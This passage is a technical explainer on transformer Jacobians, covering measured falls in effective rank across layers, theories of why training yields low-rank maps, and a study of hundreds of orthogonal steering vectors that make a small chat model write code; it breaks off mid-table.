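A residual block has the Jacobian I + G, where G comes from attention and the MLP. If the largest singular value of G is g < 1, every singular value of I + G lies between 1 − g and 1 + g, so the block has full rank. If g ≥ 1, the block can shrink a direction almost to zero but is very unlikely to shrink it to exactly zero.

For several blocks, the product expands into

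(I + G₃)(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + products of two or more G's

Emadi (2026) points out in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that the separate I is present only if the skip connection bypasses normalisation. In the older "post-norm" design, the model normalises the stream after each addition, so nothing bypasses normalisation. Even where the I is present, the other terms can cancel part of it, so it does not guarantee that every direction keeps its length.

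Normalisation does delete directions. RMSNorm, a common form, divides an activation by its root-mean-square size r. Apart from a learned rescaling of the coordinates and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its Jacobian is

(1/r)(I − hhᵀ/|h|²)

This matrix maps h to zero, because lengthening an activation does not change its normalised version. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it also removes the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. Feng and colleagues list normalisation among the designs that reduce rank.

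In the "pre-norm" design of Llama and many other language models, however, the skip connection carries the directions that normalisation deletes through the block. The block's output is h + g(norm(h)). Moving h along its own direction leaves norm(h) and therefore g unchanged, but the first term moves by the full amount, so the gain in that direction is exactly one. The deletion takes effect only at the last normalisation, just before the unembedding, because no skip connection goes around it. That removes one or two directions out of thousands, too few to explain a large near-null space.

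### The measured fall in effective rank

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (May 2026) measured the narrowing in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and OLMo 3 7B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and computed the Jacobian of every block. They then multiplied the blocks' Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product from the entropy of its squared singular values.

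In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 across 42 layers. In OLMo, the effective rank across all layers fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after. The architecture was the same in both cases, so depth and wiring alone do not produce a concentration this strong.

The early layers contributed most of the fall in Llama. Their largest singular values were about a million times their smallest, compared with a hundred to a thousand times in the middle layers. G also made up nearly all of the Jacobian in the early layers, where the ratio of its Frobenius norm to that of the whole Jacobian was as high as 0.963. This ratio declined to 0.518 with depth. The skip connection therefore did little to even out the gains in early layers.

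The higher numbers are unreliable because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama and for OLMo's multi-layer products. This capped the effective rank at 512, so the true values for those reported as 436 and 326 may be far higher. Without this cut-off, they found an effective rank of about 4,006 for the last layer of untrained OLMo. They describe trained OLMo as two orders of magnitude below its initial state, but 326 is only about eight times 42.

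The lowest numbers are more trustworthy. Gemma's 5.9 came from a calculation without the cut-off, and a later experiment with the cut-off gave the same value. That experiment also gave 7.1 instead of 6.7 for Llama and 55.5 instead of 42 for OLMo, so the OLMo result is only approximate.

### One token at a time

Fernando and Guitchounts computed their Jacobians by running each block separately, with the last token's recorded activation as its only input. The paper calls these Jacobians exact, which is true for this single-token calculation, but the model does not perform that calculation when it processes a passage. Attention normally distributes weight over all the tokens so far, whereas a single token gets a weight of 1 whatever its activation is.

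In ordinary text, changing a token's activation changes both the content that attention passes on and the weights it gives to different tokens. In the single-token set-up, the token always gets full weight, so only the content can change. In a passage, the token would share that weight with others.

Emadi's formula for attention shows what is missing. Let S be the group of tokens whose combined weight p(S) is closest to one half. The sensitivity of the weights is then proportional to

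θ = 4 p(S)(1 − p(S))

With one token, θ is zero. Emadi trained three models with 774 million parameters and estimated a lower bound on θ early in training. The median estimate stayed near the maximum of 1 in every layer and at every checkpoint sampled, even as attention became much more concentrated on particular tokens. The missing effect could therefore be substantial, although its size also depends on the weight matrices.

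The product also covers only one token position, but a change at one position can spread through attention to later positions and affect the output there.

### Averages and individual texts

Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, one per passage, and averaged them. They say they multiplied these averages in a later experiment, and their description of the main result implies that they did the same there. If so, 6.7 is the effective rank of a product of average Jacobians, which may differ from the effective rank for any single text.

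Averaging the Jacobian J over texts can raise or lower the rank. Each row of the table shows a layer with two inputs and two outputs that behaves differently on two texts. The last column averages JᵀJ instead of J. Effects from different texts cannot cancel in this average, because vᵀJᵀJv is the squared size of the effect of v and is never negative.

| Output on text 1 | Output on text 2 | Rank on each text | Rank of average J | Rank of average JᵀJ |
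|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁, 0) | (0, h₂) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (h₁, h₂) | (h₁, −h₂) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* gives a larger example of the first kind. Every matrix in a collection has the same steeply falling singular values, but a random permutation decides which direction gets which value. As the collection grows, the average approaches a matrix whose singular values are all equal. The problem also occurs in practice, since the average Jacobian's spectrum differed clearly from those of the individual Jacobians in all four language models the paper tested. These Jacobians came from whole passages, with context, and described the effect on the next token position.

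The average of cumulative Jacobians generally differs from the product of the layers' average Jacobians. The two would be equal if the layers' Jacobians varied independently from text to text, but the same text influences every layer. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the averaged Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the last layer also has rapidly falling singular values.

Evidence from individual inputs also suggests that sensitivity is strongly concentrated in a small share of directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the singular values above a set fraction of the largest in Jacobians from an activation to the logits. It found 57 in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model, and reported that 94% and 86% of directions, respectively, were near-null. Those percentages imply only about 1,000 directions in each model, while the paper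 gives 2,000 to 8,000 as the usual width of modern models, so the counts may describe only part of each Jacobian.

Even if each text involves few directions, different texts may involve different ones, so the effective rank could be small on each text but large across texts. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tried to estimate the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over texts, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, without computing the matrix. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, and counted how many features affected the output as the dictionary grew. Extrapolating the count gave about 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions, but the 95% interval ran from 545 to 5,130, so its upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions. A participation ratio of the features' effects was only about 280. These estimates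 are too uncertain to settle how many directions matter across texts.

### What the Schur experiment changes

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked which part of the layers' Jacobians causes the concentration. Their method separates a matrix's eigenvalues from the rest of its structure. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves (a complex eigenvalue represents a rotation). Eigenvalues can be a very misleading measure of how strongly a matrix stretches vectors. For example, the matrix that turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 10h₂, h₂) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

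The Schur decomposition writes any square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q is a rotation, possibly with complex entries, and Q* reverses it. Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. In the example, the only nonzero entry in N is the 10. If N is zero, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and the matrix is called normal.

They multiplied N by a factor c in every layer, kept Λ and Q unchanged, and recomputed the product across all layers. They also ran two controls, one that replaced N with a random matrix of the same overall size and one that kept Λ and N but replaced Q with a random rotation. The table gives the resulting effective ranks, all with the 512-value cut-off.

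| Change to each layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Trained OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N removed (c = 0) | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| No change (c = 1) | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N doubled (c = 2) | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by a random matrix | 216 | 349 | – |
| Q replaced by a random rotation | 16.5 | 305 | – |

Removing N raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, and doubling N strengthened the concentration. In untrained OLMo, changing c made almost no difference. Repeating the experiment on G, which omits the skip connection's identity matrix, gave similar ratios, so the identity does not cause the concentration. The random replacement for N also raised the effective rank, so the effect depends on N's structure and not just its size.

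Removing N usually makes each layer's own singular values more even, which makes the result less surprising. Much of the concentration also remains unexplained, since Llama's effective rank without N was 45, still low for a stream of 4,096 coordinates. The experiment altered only a product of averaged matrices and ran no text through the altered layers, so it cannot show that N is important to what the model computes.

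The random rotations show that alignment between layers matters more in OLMo than in Llama. In Llama, they raised the effective rank only to 16.5, so steep individual layers produce most of the narrowing even when their directions are randomly aligned. In OLMo, they raised it to 305, so the trained orientation is essential to the narrowing.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the alignment between adjacent layers directly and found little. They compared the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. The overlap was about 1.6% in Llama, which is what random directions would give, and about twice that in trained OLMo. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) did find alignment in more than 30 models, and the amount correlated with benchmark performance, but it left out the skip connection and tested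 whether different blocks share singular vectors.

### Exact reconstruction with frozen nonlinearities

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) found a similar concentration in a different kind of matrix. Many open language models have no additive bias terms, so each operation amounts to multiplying its input by something that depends on that input. RMSNorm multiplies by 1/r, attention multiplies by its weights, and the activation function Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). Golden fixed these multipliers at the values they take on a particular prompt, then differentiated the network to get the matrix.

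The detached Jacobian contains one matrix for each input token. If we multiply each token's vector by its matrix and add the results, we get the model's final activation. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the relative error was about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. An ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way.

This accuracy holds only for the prompt that supplied the multipliers. Take f(h) = h² and write it as h · h. If we freeze one factor at 3, we get 3h, which correctly gives 9 at h = 3, but its slope is 3 and the true derivative is 6. At h = 3.1 the function equals 9.61, the ordinary linear approximation gives 9.6, and the frozen version gives 9.3. The detached Jacobian therefore does not measure sensitivity. For normalisation, the ordinary Jacobian maps changes along h to zero, while the frozen version maps h to the normalised output.

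Golden measured the stable rank of the detached Jacobian from the input up to each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and found that it fell with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts report that it fell to between about 1 and 3. Stable rank is never higher than the entropy-based measure for the same matrix, so the spectrum could be much like the one with an effective rank of 6.7. The strongest output directions were often meaningful. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", they decoded to candidate next words such as "most".

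For any input x and output y, the rank-1 matrix yxᵀ/|x|² turns x into y exactly, but so do many matrices of full rank. The exact reconstruction is therefore not evidence of low rank. The low stable rank is a separate finding about how the model's weights combine with the frozen multipliers. Fernando and Guitchounts regard its agreement with their result as strong evidence of progressive narrowing. The low stable rank suggests that the weights amplify a few directions more than others, but it can't confirm how the model responds to a change in an activation.

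### Why distinct prompts stay distinct

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer with random initial weights, any two different prompts have different final activations at their last tokens with probability one, even if most differences shrink on their way through the network. This remains true after any finite number of training steps.

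The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final activations as a function of the weights. The usual components of a transformer are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate them, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random weights separate them with probability one. There are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. A training step is also an analytic function of the weights, and it almost never maps a region with volume to a set without any. A similar argument shows that random square matrices almost surely have full rank.

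A search of six language models found no collisions among about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two last-token activations was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer.

The theorem allows the Jacobian's singular values to fall off steeply, because a small singular value is still not zero. For example, the map from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, 0.0001h₂) sends different inputs to different outputs, but it shrinks differences in h₂ by a factor of 10,000.

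Even with an exact null space, all prompts could still produce distinct activations, because the set of prompts is finite. Projecting a few dots on a sheet of paper onto a line removes a whole direction, but for almost every line, no two dots land in the same place. The theorem does not cover the activations that lie between those of actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not injective on arbitrary real-valued inputs and are invertible only on inputs made of actual tokens.

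The smallest distance in Llama grows with depth, which can happen even if each layer contracts most of the differences it receives. One likely cause is that the whole stream tends to grow with depth. Another is that prompts ending in the same token start with the same vector at that position, and attention then adds information about their different contexts at every layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues used the result to recover prompts from activations. Their algorithm works through the text from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activation. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly in GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the activations at every position, and it is guaranteed to work only if any noise is smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two most similar candidate tokens.

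A feature can pass through a weakly stretched direction and remain recoverable, as long as the difference it makes is larger than the noise and rounding error at the point where a later computation uses it. Effective rank does not count the directions that survive, so it does not limit how many features can pass through. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude otherwise from their measurements, writing that the bottleneck "bounds from above how many independent features" a forward pass can carry from the input to the output.

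## Why training produces low-rank maps

Fernando and Guitchounts found that OLMo's cumulative Jacobian was far more concentrated after training than before. The most developed explanation for this kind of change is weight decay. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. In a deep network without skip connections, that penalty is close to a penalty on rank.

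### The cost of a direction

Suppose a network has L linear layers, so its Jacobian is the product A = W_L … W₂W₁. Many different sets of layers give the same product, and weight decay favours the set with the smallest weights. With a single direction, each layer is one number w, and the numbers multiply to s. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so

w₁² + … + w_L² ≥ L s^(2/L)

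The two sides are equal when every layer multiplies by s^(1/L). For a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, …, each layer can stretch direction i by sᵢ^(1/L), provided its output directions line up with the next layer's input directions. Dai and colleagues (2021) showed that no other arrangement has a smaller total, so the minimum cost of A is

L ∑ sᵢ^(2/L)

Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, expands this formula for large L. Because s^(2/L) equals exp((2/L) ln s), it is approximately 1 + (2/L) ln s for each non-zero singular value. The cost is then approximately

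L × rank + 2 ∑ ln sᵢ

The table gives the exact cost of one direction at three depths.

| Singular value | 1 layer | 2 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 37 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a one-layer linear network, the weight decay penalty for a singular value of 10 is 10,000 times the penalty for one of 0.1. With 32 layers it is only a third larger, so shrinking a singular value from 10 to 0.1 reduces the penalty only modestly, and most of the reduction comes from setting it to zero, which lowers the rank.

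The best solution either keeps a direction at nearly full size or drops it entirely. Suppose the singular value that best fits the data is t, the network's is s, and training minimizes the error ½(t − s)² plus 0.005 times the sum of squared weights. In a 32-layer network, keeping any direction of moderate size adds about 0.15 to this total. If t = 0.6, dropping the direction adds 0.18, so the best solution keeps it, with s about 0.58. If t = 0.5, dropping it adds only 0.125, so the best solution sets s to exactly zero.

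### Jacobian rank and bottleneck rank

The Jacobian of a nonlinear network changes with the input, so "the rank of the function" needs a definition. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) gives two. The Jacobian rank is the maximum rank of the input-output Jacobian over all inputs. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be written as a map from the input to k numbers, followed by a map from those k numbers to the output.

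The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank, but it can be lower. For example, the identity function on a circle has Jacobian rank 1, because there is only one direction along the circle at each point. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because any continuous map from a circle to a line sends at least two points to the same place, and no later step could separate them.

For a fully connected network with ReLU or similar activation functions, Jacot proved that the minimum cost of a function, divided by L, ends up between these two ranks as L grows. The upper bound comes from a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, whose last few layers produce the output, and whose middle layers copy the k numbers. Each copying layer adds k to the cost, and nearly all layers in a very deep network are copying layers, so the cost divided by L approaches k.

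The lower limit extends the linear formula to Jacobians. If P is the network's total squared weight norm and sᵢ are the singular values of its Jacobian at any input, then

∑ sᵢ^(2/L) ≤ P/L

This inequality limits the number of directions outside the near-null space. In a 32-layer network, each singular value above 0.01 adds at least 0.75 to the left-hand side. If the layers' squared norms average 10, at most 13 singular values can exceed 0.01. At the scale of a language model, the limit would be too high to matter, even if the inequality applied to transformers. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a squared norm of about 6,700, which would allow more than 4,096 singular values above 0.01.

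The theory also predicts too much compression. A function can map any finite training set onto a line, keeping the examples distinct, and then map the line to the correct outputs. For a fixed training set and a deep enough network, the fitting solution with the smallest parameter norm therefore has a Jacobian of approximately rank 1, even if the true function needs more dimensions. Jacot's 2023 paper reports that such solutions never appeared in its experiments when the network fitted the data. A line that passes through every example has to twist sharply, which makes the output very sensitive to changes in the weights. Gradient descent with a reasonably large step size tends to be unstable at such solutions.

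### Almost all layers become k-dimensional

The 2023 paper also proves that low rank spreads through the network. The theorem covers fully connected networks and assumes that the total squared weight norm is at most kL + c, where c does not grow with depth, and that the Jacobian has rank exactly k at some input. Each layer's weight matrix then lies at some distance from a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. The squared distances, added over all layers, come to at most

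c − 2 ∑ ln sᵢ

where sᵢ are the k non-zero singular values of the Jacobian. If this limit is 5 and the network has 100 layers, at least 90 layers have a squared distance of 0.5 or less. In most layers, then, the singular values beyond the k-th are small, and they shrink at least as fast as 1/√L as the network gets deeper. They need not be zero.

For the activations to be approximately k-dimensional too, they must not grow so large that the small singular values matter. To ensure this, Jacot also assumes that the weight norm is spread evenly over the layers and that the squared size of the Jacobian with respect to the weights grows no faster than L. Large learning rates favour the second condition. Almost all layers then have approximately k-dimensional activations, and the exceptions in experiments were mostly near the input and output.

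In one of these experiments, fully connected networks of different depths learned an artificial task with a bottleneck rank of 2. Deeper networks had fewer large singular values in their middle layers. Within each range of depths that gave the same rank, the squared weight norm grew linearly with depth, with that rank as the slope. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

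In another experiment, a 25-layer network had to predict how the error of a simple optimisation problem would fall from a given starting vector. The answer depends almost entirely on two quantities, the vector's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. The trained network's middle weight matrices had two large singular values. Its activations were nearly the same for starting vectors that differed only by a rotation around the axis, so the network ignored the directions that made no difference to the answer.

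### Local rank during training

In *Learning to Compress*, Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) measured how each layer's local rank changes during training. They define local rank as the rank of the Jacobian from the input to that layer, averaged over the data, and estimate it by counting the singular values above a fixed threshold. They trained a three-layer network on artificial Gaussian data with 100 inputs and two outputs, and a four-layer network on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In both networks, the local rank of every layer fell markedly late in training.

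This fall is hard to interpret because the threshold does not depend on the largest singular value. If training halved every singular value, the number above the threshold could fall even though the relative spectrum stayed the same. The theory is also weaker than the experimental results, since it guarantees a low local rank in only one layer of a network with the smallest possible weights.

The theory explains how low rank could arise without weight decay. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the weights. Under certain assumptions, the proportions between the weights then approach those of a solution that meets the conditions for minimal weight norm. A language model cannot reach this regime if the same context has different continuations in the training data, because no set of weights predicts all of them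 with certainty.

Patel and Shwartz Ziv interpret the falling rank through the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation T keeps information about the label Y and discards other information about the input X. Formally, it minimises

I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets the importance of prediction. If X and Y are Gaussian, the best T is a linear map of X plus noise, and the rank of that map increases by one each time β passes a critical value. Networks trained on this objective with Gaussian data followed the pattern, with local rank rising in steps.

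On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, local rank also rose with β but accuracy fell, which is odd because a higher β gives prediction more weight. The interpretation also has a more basic problem, because a small singular value loses information only if noise or rounding hides what remains. The Gaussian theorem includes noise, but the ordinary networks in which local rank fell do not, so their falling rank shows reduced sensitivity but not necessarily a loss of information.

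### Low-rank updates with smooth activation functions

Gradient descent can also favour a few directions because the gradient has few large singular values. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) prove that in a two-layer network with K outputs and many more inputs, each step of gradient descent changes the first layer mostly within a subspace of about 2K dimensions. The initial weights and the first gradient determine this subspace, so it is known before training starts. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, small initial weights with equal singular values, and a fixed second layer.

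In experiments, the pattern extended to four-layer networks, other loss functions and other optimisers. It was weaker with Adam and Muon, which are common in language-model training, and with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Xu and colleagues then built networks whose hidden layers had only 2K dimensions. For Fashion MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels and fall into ten classes, that meant 20 dimensions. These networks matched the full ones when they started in the predicted subspace, but did much worse when they started in a random one. On another image task, a narrow classifier on top of frozen image features was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the full one, and doubling its width to 4K closed much of the gap.

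The theorem is about changes in weights, so its consequences for the Jacobian also depend on the initial weights. In the four-layer experiments, every singular value of the first three layers started at 0.1. A direction that training does not change therefore shrinks to roughly a thousandth of its size over those layers, while the trained directions can grow. The near-null space in such a network comes mostly from the initialisation. If the initial weights had preserved the size of every direction, the same low-rank updates would have left the other directions intact. A transformer is closer to this case because its skip connections carry every direction from the start, so low-rank updates alone would not explain a large near-null space.

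### How skip connections change the cost

Skip connections also change the weight-norm argument. A layer in a plain network needs nonzero weights to copy a direction, but a residual layer copies it with weights of zero, so the penalty of 32 for an unchanged direction disappears.

With one weight per layer, a residual layer multiplies the direction by 1 + x and adds a penalty of x². Keeping the direction unchanged adds no penalty. To multiply it by 10 over 32 layers, each layer needs x ≈ 0.075, for a total penalty of 0.18. Shrinking it to a tenth has a penalty of 0.15. Removing it completely requires x = −1 in one layer, which has a penalty of 1, the largest of these. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to show that the total penalty for a given change falls in proportion to 1/L,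 where L is the number of layers. If each block multiplies two weight matrices, as the MLPs in most transformers do, the penalty no longer approaches zero as depth increases, but keeping the direction unchanged still adds none.

*Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) studies leaky residual networks, which lie between the two designs. At each layer, the skip connection loses a fixed share of the activation, and the weights have to replace whatever the network needs to keep. The penalty for replacing a k-dimensional activation is about k, so training again favors low rank. When the total leak is large, the activations move quickly to a low-dimensional form, change slowly through most of the network, and move quickly to the output at the end. A network that learned a function that maps 20 dimensions to 5 and back to 20 recovered the 5-dimensional bottleneck.

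This structure is harder to observe without a leak. It could still appear because, without bias terms, an ordinary residual network with very large outputs is mathematically equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs. Cross-entropy training tends to enlarge the outputs, so the pressure toward this structure may build up slowly.

Something similar may happen in language models. The residual stream usually grows with depth, and the final normalisation divides the stream by its size. If the stream grows 20-fold, a direction that the layers only copy has a twentieth of its original share after normalisation. The layers would have to amplify that direction to preserve its influence on the logits, and amplifying, unlike copying, adds to the weight norm. This would concentrate sensitivity in the amplified directions without deleting the others, but none of these theorems establishes this for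 transformers.

### Labels and gradient noise

A network may also end up with few dimensions because its task requires few distinctions. Classifiers trained for a long time often show neural collapse, in which the final activations of all examples in a class converge to one point and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the final activations on the training data then occupy nine dimensions, however wide the network is.

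Súkeník and colleagues prove that in deep residual networks and transformers with weight penalties, the best solutions approach neural collapse as depth increases. The cause differs from that in plain networks. Normalisation fixes the length of the final activations, and the last weight matrix can be smallest when the activations of different classes point in very different directions. The hidden layers can arrange this while adding almost nothing to the penalty. For blocks with two weight matrices in the MLP, the proof requires the penalty on the hidden layers to weaken as depth grows. In experiments on images and film reviews, using networks of 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks also showed stronger collapse.

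This result implies little about Jacobians, because the proof builds a network that moves the training examples to their destinations one at a time and places no limit on how the network responds to other inputs. The result also does not carry over to language pretraining, where one context can have many continuations and Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse. A language model has to distinguish among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so a shortage of labels probably does not explain an effective rank below 10.

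Gradient noise is another possible cause of low rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all reduce the rank of weight matrices, and that the effect requires weight decay. A counting argument makes this plausible. In a fully connected layer, each training example adds a matrix of rank 1 to the gradient, so a batch of B examples gives an update of rank at most B. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps, so the weights consist mainly of the updates from that period, whose combined rank is at most about B/(ηλ).

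For language models, this number is too large to explain low rank. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and weight decay λ of 0.1, updates fade over about 33,000 steps, and each batch may contain millions of tokens. The sum of so many updates can easily have full rank. Noise could still reinforce an existing tendency toward low rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) cites earlier work that found this effect in deep linear networks.

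### Weight decay in attention layers

The weight-norm argument applies most directly to a transformer's attention heads, because each head multiplies its query and key matrices, and its value and output matrices, with no nonlinearity in between. The query-key product determines how strongly tokens attend to each other, and the value-output product determines what the head writes to the residual stream. If a product has singular values sᵢ, the smallest possible sum of squared weights in its two factors is 2∑sᵢ, so weight decay on the factors penalises the sum of the product's singular values.

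Kobayashi and colleagues work out a simple case in which two linear layers have to reproduce a target matrix from uncorrelated inputs, with a penalty of strength λ. In the best product of the two layers, the target's singular values larger than λ shrink by λ and the rest become zero. If the target's singular values are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the product has singular values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other two are zero. With a single matrix, the same penalty would multiply all five by 2/3, so the matrix would keep full rank.

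They also prove that, under idealised gradient descent with bounded weights, the penalty on the factors approaches this penalty on the product exponentially fast. Weight decay can therefore lower the rank long before training converges. In a transformer with 125 million parameters trained on text, stronger decay reduced the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In Llama 2 7B, the sizes of paired weights in the two factors nearly matched, as the theory predicts.

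At ordinary strengths, however, weight decay may reduce rank only slightly. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters and found that the common decay strength of 0.1 left the attention products nearly full rank. Full rank here is the size of a head, which is much smaller than the width of the stream. Raising the strength to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–output product close to full rank. The value–output product matters more for the Jacobian because it carries changes in an activation into the stream even when the attention weights stay fixed.

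The results therefore cover different networks and different objects.

| Source | Networks | What becomes low-dimensional |
|---|---|---|
| Jacot (2022 and 2023) | Fully connected | Jacobian, weights and activations |
| Patel and Shwartz Ziv | Fully connected, 3 and 4 layers | Jacobian from input to layer |
| Xu and colleagues | Fully connected (proof for 2 layers only) and an image classifier's final layers | Weight updates |
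| Jacot and Kaiser | Leaky residual networks without attention | Weights and activations |
| Súkeník and colleagues | Residual networks and transformers, for classification | Final activations on training data |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Han and colleagues | Transformers | Products of attention weights |

The results about Jacobians cover only fully connected networks, and the results about transformers concern objects other than Jacobians. A transformer's cumulative Jacobian can be strongly concentrated in a few directions even if its attention weights are nearly full rank, because modest differences in gain between directions compound over dozens of layers. Weight decay could contribute by making those differences larger. One could test this directly by training the same transformer at several weight decay strengths and comparing the Jacobians.

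## Why different steering vectors can have the same effect

In July 2024, Jacob G-W found more than 800 steering vectors that were all perpendicular to one another and each made a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write computer code (*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*). Jacob G-W called this "very weird", and it is strange if a steering vector is supposed to be the model's direction for a concept. The coding vectors span more than a third of the 2,048 dimensions in the model's residual stream.

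### The search for perpendicular vectors

Jacob G-W started from a vector of norm (length) 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. An earlier method had found this vector by searching for ones that change later activations as much as possible. To find each substitute for it, the algorithm adds a new vector at layer 8, runs the model on a request it normally refuses, and averages the layer-16 activations over the tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the new vector to bring this average closer to the one the original vector produces. After every step, the algorithm removes the new vector's components along the original vector and all the substitutes found so far.

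For roughly the first 700 substitutes, the model's next-token prediction at the last token of that one prompt was almost the same as under the original vector. The KL divergence between the two probability distributions stayed close to zero, then jumped between low and high values, and finally remained high. Until the vectors numbered in the 800s, the written answers were mostly code, usually Python and occasionally another language. After about the 1,030th vector, they were mostly refusals or plain-text answers to the request.

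The substitutes were much longer than the original, with norms of about 20. Nothing in the algorithm penalised length. When G-W shortened some of them to norm 7, the model refused the request, as it did without steering.

### The null-space explanation

A large null space would explain the result simply. Let J be the Jacobian from layer 8 to layer 16. If Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same first-order effect. Every coding vector could contain the same effective part p, which lies in the sensitive subspace, plus a different inert part that makes it perpendicular to the others. The differences between coding vectors would then have to lie in the null space, or very near it, and for 800 vectors these differences span 799 dimensions.

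We can work out how large p could be. Bessel's inequality states that a vector's squared components along perpendicular directions add up to no more than its squared length. Suppose there are m coding vectors of norm R. The inert parts are perpendicular to p, so the dot product of p with each coding vector is |p|², and the component of p along that vector's direction is |p|²/R. Adding the squares gives

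m |p|⁴/R² ≤ |p|²

and therefore

m ≤ R²/|p|²

With R = 20 and m = 800, |p| is at most about 0.7, a tenth of the original vector's norm. About 99% of the original vector's squared length would then have to be inert too, which is hard to believe because the vector was chosen for its large effect on later activations. If the layers in between were linear, the most effective vector of norm 7 would lie entirely in the sensitive subspace. Then |p| would be 7, and at most eight perpendicular vectors of norm 20 could share p.

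The null-space explanation could still hold if a tenth of the original vector's push were enough to produce code. But a random vector of norm 20 typically has a component of about 0.44 (20/√2048) along any given direction. If a component of 0.7 along one direction were enough, about one random vector in 18 would also make the model write code, which seems far too many.

In a similar debate among readers of the post, one suggested that all the vectors might have a cosine of about 0.3 with one true coding direction, and that this would be easy in a high-dimensional space. Another replied that, by their calculation, at most 23 nearly perpendicular vectors can have that cosine with a single direction. For exactly perpendicular vectors, Bessel's inequality lowers the limit to 11, and 800 such vectors can share a cosine of at most 0.035 with the direction.

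### What happens when the vectors are averaged

If every coding vector contains p, averaging them leaves p unchanged, so a linear network would write code when steered with the average. But the average of the first 20 substitutes produced an ordinary refusal. The average of three made the model comply in plain text, and the average of two sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture.

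One reader pointed out that averaging n perpendicular vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm 20/√n. For 20 vectors this is 4.5, below the norm of 7 at which single substitutes had already failed. G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the model wrote code again. This explains why the averages failed, but also counts against a shared linear effect, since p should have worked without the extra length.

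Suppose instead that each vector's contribution to the response is proportional to its amount raised to some power q, and that the contributions add up. The average of n vectors then has n^(1 − q) times the effect of one vector, and the rescaled average has n^(1 − q/2) times the effect of one vector.

| Power q | Average of 20 vectors | Same average, rescaled to norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 1 | 4.5 |
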